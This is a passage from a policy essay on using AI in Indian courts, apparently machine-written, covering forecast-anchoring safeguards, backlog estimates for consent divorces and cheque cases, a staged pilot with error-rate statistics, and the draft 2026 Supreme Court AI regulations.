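To reduce anchoring, the judge could write down a provisional decision with brief reasons after argument, and only then open the forecast. If the two differed, the judge would reconsider the case and record whether the decision changed and why.

If a judge and a forecast were each right in 90% of the same 1,000 cases and made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree in 180 cases, and the judge would be right in half of those. If the judge then reconsidered those 180 cases, fixing half of the 90 mistakes but wrongly changing 10% of the 90 correct decisions, 64 results would be wrong instead of 100. That is more than the 50 in the best case for showing the forecast first, but only nine people would lose cases they should have won because of the forecast, instead of 40.

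In ten of the remaining cases, the judge and the forecast would both be wrong and nobody would notice. There would probably be more such cases in practice, because a misleading document can make both wrong.

The second look takes time, so this approach improves decisions without making them faster. Judges might also rush the provisional decision if they knew the software would check it, and they may be reluctant to change a view they have already written down. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Those people were not judges, but judges could be just as unwilling to change their minds.

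Judges can also get useful help from AI without a predicted verdict. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges an AI assistant for research and drafting. They estimate that courts resolved 6.3% more cases in a district where a typical share of judges had both the assistant and specific training. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing showed little sign of a change in gender or religious bias. The training steered judges towards using the assistant to improve and summarise text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

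In a cheque case, a similar assistant could list the dates, mark any missed deadline and set out each side's explanation of the debt, with links to the evidence. The lawyers could then start with the points in dispute, and neither would have to begin by arguing against a predicted result.

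## Estimating the time saved and testing a pilot

AI divorce courts would barely reduce India's backlog. Even if they took over every mutual-consent divorce, they would probably free about 0.3% of trial judges' time. A better reason to try AI is to spare couples repeated trips to court, and a pilot could test whether it does that safely. But a pilot of a few thousand cases couldn't show that AI is safe enough to grant divorces without a judge.

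### The backlog

A week before Justice Bagchi spoke, Mohanty (2026), in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, put the backlog at more than 58 million cases. It was 53.9 million at the end of 2025, according to Moneylife's *Court Case Pendency Rises to 5.39 Crore* (2026), so it was growing by roughly 13,000 cases a day. Nearly nine in ten pending cases are in the district courts. In July 2026, the National Judicial Data Grid, the courts' public database, showed 49.8 million cases there, 6.4 million in the High Courts and 95,936 in the Supreme Court, according to Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026).

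Family courts hold only about 2% of the total. *Family Courts* (2024), a written answer to Parliament from the Ministry of Law and Justice, lists 812 courts. In 2023 they received 825,502 cases, disposed of 826,889 and had 1,143,915 pending, excluding Delhi, which sent no figures. The numbers are slightly inconsistent, because pending cases rose by about 13,000 although the courts finished slightly more cases than they received. But they suggest that family courts are roughly keeping up. In Odisha, the backlog fell a little in February and March 2026, according to the Orissa High Court's *Institution, Disposal & Pendency of Cases in the Family Courts* (2026).

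According to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026), the law minister attributed the backlog to the fact that cases depend on complicated facts, difficult evidence and the cooperation of lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants. Little of this applies to couples who agree to divorce.

### How many couples file together

Nobody publishes a national count of mutual-consent petitions. When the Kerala news site Onmanorama reported on figures from 2015, it pointed out that the government keeps no divorce statistics. The 2024 answer to Parliament doesn't separate divorces from other family cases.

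Local figures allow a rough estimate of how many joint divorce petitions India receives each year. Kerala's family courts receive about 30,000 divorce petitions a year (Onmanorama, 2025), about 35% of the 84,610 family cases filed there in 2023. In Pune, Urunkar (*Pune*) counted 3,152 joint petitions in 20 months around 2020, and 4,273 from one spouse alone. If both counts cover the same length of time, 42% of the petitions were joint. Applying both percentages to the whole country gives about 125,000 joint petitions a year.

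That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Kerala has unusually many divorces, and Uttar Pradesh, which has more than a third of India's family court cases, may have proportionally far fewer. Data from other cities don't resolve this uncertainty. Gupta (2025), in *Matrimonial sites, social media emerge as primary cause for domestic discord*, reported about 150 joint petitions a month in Bhopal, which alone make up about 4% of Madhya Pradesh's family cases. In Chandigarh, 32 of the 35 divorces decided in the first half of 2024 were by consent, according to Upadhyay (2024). But people there filed 590 matrimonial cases in the same months, so the high share of consent divorces mostly shows that contested cases take longer. A range of 50,000 to 300,000 petitions a year seems wide enough to include the true figure.

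### How much judge time they use

India had 20,018 serving trial judges at the end of 2023. If each sits for five hours a day on 240 days a year, together they sit for about 24 million hours a year. The table shows the number of joint petitions multiplied by the judge time each one takes, counting both motions. The minutes per petition are assumed, and the last row also assumes that every petition goes to a family court with one judge.

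| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint petitions a year | 50,000 | 125,000 | 300,000 |
| Judge time for each | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total judge hours | 12,500 | 62,500 | 300,000 |
| Equivalent in full-time judges | 10 | 52 | 250 |
| Share of all trial judges' time | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.2% |
| Share of family court judges' time | 1.3% | 6.4% | 31% |

In the middle case, AI courts would free the equivalent of 52 judges. If each of those judges finished other cases at the average family court's pace, about 1,060 a year, together they would finish about 55,000 more cases a year. The national backlog grows by that many in about four days. Filling 1% of vacant trial judges' posts would add about as much judge time. At the end of 2023, 5,330 of these posts were vacant, and Mohanty's figure for 2026 is higher.

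The saving is also smaller if a judge still signs. If preparing the file with AI cut the judge's work from 30 minutes to 10, the courts would save about 35 judges' worth of time instead of 52.

The gain could still matter inside family courts. At the high end of the range, it would free almost a third of their judges' time for custody and maintenance cases, enough for a wife waiting for maintenance to notice. So the proposal makes more sense as a way to help family courts than as an answer to a backlog of 58 million cases.

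AI could save far more time on the routine tasks that former Chief Justice Chandrachud recommended it for, such as transcription. According to Jagran, he said these tasks take up most of judges' time. That may be an exaggeration, but if better transcription saved each trial judge only ten minutes a day, that would save about 800,000 hours a year, or 13 times the middle estimate for divorces.

### Whether routine cases make up 60% of litigation

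Justice Manmohan's estimate was much more ambitious. He said that if AI handled small offences, traffic fines and bounced cheques, "more than 60 per cent of our litigation would get resolved" (The Free Press Journal, 2025). On today's figures, that would be about 35 million cases.

Cheque cases make up only a small part of that. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Cases Registered Under NIA, 1881* (2025) counted 4,474,576 pending in July 2025, about 8% of the backlog. ThePrint's *SC panel, NALSA move to keep banking disputes out of courts* (2026) gives a figure of 8 million. The number can't have risen that far in nine months, because new cheque cases exceeded finished ones by only 179,000 in all of 2024, so the two sources must count differently. Even with ThePrint's figure, traffic fines and small offences would have to account for another 27 million cases.

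They may do so if every traffic fine counts as a case. But a fine takes a few minutes and a property trial takes days, so a group's share of cases can be very different from its share of the work. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases take ten minutes each of a judge's time and the other 40 take five hours each. Automating the 60 would save less than 5% of the judge's time.

Cheque cases are still a better target than divorces if the aim is to reduce the backlog. Courts received 1,220,548 of them in 2024. If each needs an hour of judge time in total, they use about 5% of trial judges' time, nearly 20 times the middle estimate for joint petitions. Many are also badly delayed. The legal target for a verdict is six months, but 58% of the pending cases are more than two years old. In the Delhi High Court's *Gng Stock Holdings Pvt. Ltd vs Geeta Monga* (2026), a company asked for help with a complaint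 that had been pending for almost six years.

Many of these cases are delayed because the court can't get the accused to appear, and faster decisions wouldn't help with that. Settling more disputes before they reach court might help. ThePrint reported that Justice Vikram Nath of the Supreme Court had urged banks, which bring many cheque cases, to try mediation first.

### Running a pilot in stages

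A pilot of AI in consent divorces should begin with judges handling joint petitions as usual while the AI reads the same papers and records whether it would approve or query each file. Neither the judge nor the couple would see its answers, so its mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

This works for dates and documents but not for private questions about violence. If a wife told the AI that her husband had threatened her, the people running the pilot would know about the threat but the judge wouldn't. Regulation 36 of the draft Regulations bars courts from using test results in any real decision, so on a strict reading they couldn't tell the judge. The pilot should either postpone these interviews or have a counsellor follow up every disclosure at once. The draft needs an exception for people in danger.

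The next step is to compare the AI's answers with the judges' decisions, without assuming that the judges were right. When they differ, a retired judge and a counsellor could examine the case without knowing which answer came from the AI. They should also examine some cases where the AI and the judge agreed, because a well-coached spouse may have misled both. Testers could add invented files with known faults, such as a petition filed a day early, to see how many the AI catches.

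In the third stage, judges would use the AI's work but still review every case. The court should draw lots to decide which couples get the new procedure. If couples chose for themselves, those with simple cases and good phones would probably volunteer first and make the AI look better than it was. The court should also record how long each judge spends on a file, because the recorded error rate could fall just because judges have stopped looking for errors.

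A court should consider reducing review only then, starting with the review of dates and documents. Present law requires a judge to decide every divorce, so a good result could justify a shorter hearing for an easy case but not removing the judge.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decrees | Check a random sample of finished files against the original records | Forged papers may pass the second check too |
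| Missed pressure | Counsellors interview a random sample of spouses in private, some months later | Some spouses will still be afraid to answer |
| Waiting time | Compare the days from filing to decree with the ordinary procedure | Couples cause some delays, and the law requires others |
| Withdrawals | Count them and ask why | A rise may mean that more spouses know they can withdraw |
| Complaints | Accept them by phone, on paper and in person | The people under most pressure may complain least |

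Withdrawals are the easiest result to misread. A pilot with no withdrawals would be more worrying than one with some, but a manager who wants the pilot to succeed might treat each one as a failure. The court should track every petition until it ends. Urunkar counted 3,152 consent cases filed in Pune and 1,912 completed, but those totals don't show how many of the remaining couples were still waiting and how many had changed their minds.

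Some courts lack the staff for the follow-up interviews. In Nagpur, half the marriage counsellor posts were vacant while divorce filings rose from 2,596 in 2024 to 3,952 in 2025, according to The Hitavada's *Weakening ties* (2026).

### What 3,000 cases without an error would prove

If the pilot handles 3,000 cases and nobody finds a wrong decree, the true error rate is unlikely to be higher than about 1 in 1,000, but it could be that high. At that rate, each case would have a 99.9% chance of being right, so the chance of getting all 3,000 right would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

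Under the statistical rule of three, the true error rate after *n* cases without an error could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, though it could also be much lower or even zero. Over 100,000 decrees, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 wrongly ended marriages, some of them discovered only after one spouse had remarried.

The last column of the table shows how long one court with Bhopal's 1,800 joint petitions a year would need.

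| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decrees in 100,000 at that rate | Time needed in Bhopal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Nearly 17 years |

A single error in 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

These limits are too optimistic if the follow-up misses some wrong decrees. If it finds only 70% of them, finding none in 3,000 cases is still consistent with a rate of up to 143 in 100,000. If serious pressure affects 3% of joint petitions, as the earlier screening example assumed, about 90 of the 3,000 couples would include a spouse under such pressure, and a pilot that found no such cases would almost certainly have missed them.

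Small groups are harder to protect because the pilot will include fewer of their cases. If only 150 of the 3,000 cases involve a spouse who can't read, the error rate for those cases could be as high as 1 in 50 even if the pilot finds no errors among them. The same problem applies to poorer couples and speakers of smaller languages, so the pilot should include more people from these groups than an ordinary sample would. It should also report results separately for women and men, because a tool could have a low overall error rate even if most of its errors were failures to spot wives who had been pressured.

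Developers now release new AI models every few months, so a 20-month pilot would probably last longer than the model being tested stays current. Results for the old model are only weak evidence about its replacement. The court could test the new model on stored files before switching, but it couldn't repeat the interviews.

### Comparing the AI with human judges

AI need not be perfect if judges make more mistakes, but nobody knows how many consent decrees Indian judges get wrong. Successful appeals show that mistakes happen, but not how often. Champa Kumari's decree stood for more than two years before the Jharkhand High Court cancelled it, and a spouse without a lawyer might never have got it cancelled. England's early divorces can't be used to estimate the error rate either, because a computer search could find them but couldn't reveal that a spouse had been pressured.

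An AI court could wrongly grant more or fewer consent divorces than judges do. If judges wrongly grant 1 in 200, an AI that wrongly granted 1 in 1,000 would prevent 400 wrong decrees in every 100,000. If judges wrongly grant only 1 in 10,000, the same AI would add 90.

So the pilot should run the same private follow-up interviews with couples whom judges divorced in the ordinary way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between mistake rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 couples in each group, and more if the interviews missed some mistakes. At two hours a couple and 500 rupees an hour, the interviews would cost 60 lakh rupees (six million), about 1% of the money set aside for AI and other new technology in the current phase of the eCourts programme. They would also give India its first real estimate of how well its courts check consent.

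### What the draft Regulations would require

The draft contains many of the procedures such a pilot would need. Regulation 35 of the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would require a written assessment of an AI system's training data, security and risks of bias and error before anyone could approve it for a court. The assessment would also have to explain how the court would put right any harm.

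Regulation 36 suits the silent stage because it provides for tests of accuracy, reliability and fairness over a limited period. The body that approves AI systems must see the results before it decides on wider use, but the tests are optional, because that body "may" order them "in suitable cases". The draft also has no separate trial stage in which judges use the AI under close observation, which is when a court would find out whether they defer to it too much.

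After approval, each court would list the system in an AI register, along with its audits and any incidents (regulation 37). Audits would have to be done "in-house" at least once a year, and the court could not send its code or data to outsiders to audit elsewhere (regulation 38). This protects couples' privacy, but a court that had promoted an AI system would also be auditing it. Letting independent researchers work on the court's premises would reduce this problem, and the wording seems to allow it.

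Regulation 39 would create a database of incidents and make High Courts share what they learned. If the Kerala High Court found that its software had misread withdrawal emails, other High Courts would learn of it. The regulation requires remedial measures "without delay", but it doesn't require a search for other couples affected by the same fault. England's court service fixed its date error in 2022 but didn't look for similar cases until 2024. An Indian court could do the same without clearly breaking this rule.

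Courts would also have to review, within a year, the AI tools they already use (regulation 41) and keep a tested plan for working without AI if a system fails (regulation 42). For divorces, that plan requires judges who can take the cases back, and a state would have none available if it had moved its family court judges to other work because AI was handling joint petitions.

The draft sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of test cases or point at which a pilot must stop. A general rule for all court AI probably couldn't set such limits, because a wrong hearing date matters much less than a wrong divorce. But regulation 24 would let a new national body, led by a Supreme Court judge, set minimum standards, which could include separate ones for divorce. The body should set these before any pilot begins, because a court that has already spent money on a system will be tempted to accept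 whatever error rate it finds.

The draft also doesn't give a spouse the right to ask for a human hearing. A wife who distrusts the system could only ask the supervising officer to reject its output under regulation 40. As long as a judge must still decide every divorce, she can raise her doubts with the judge. If Parliament removed the judge, the new law would need to give her the right to ask for a human hearing.
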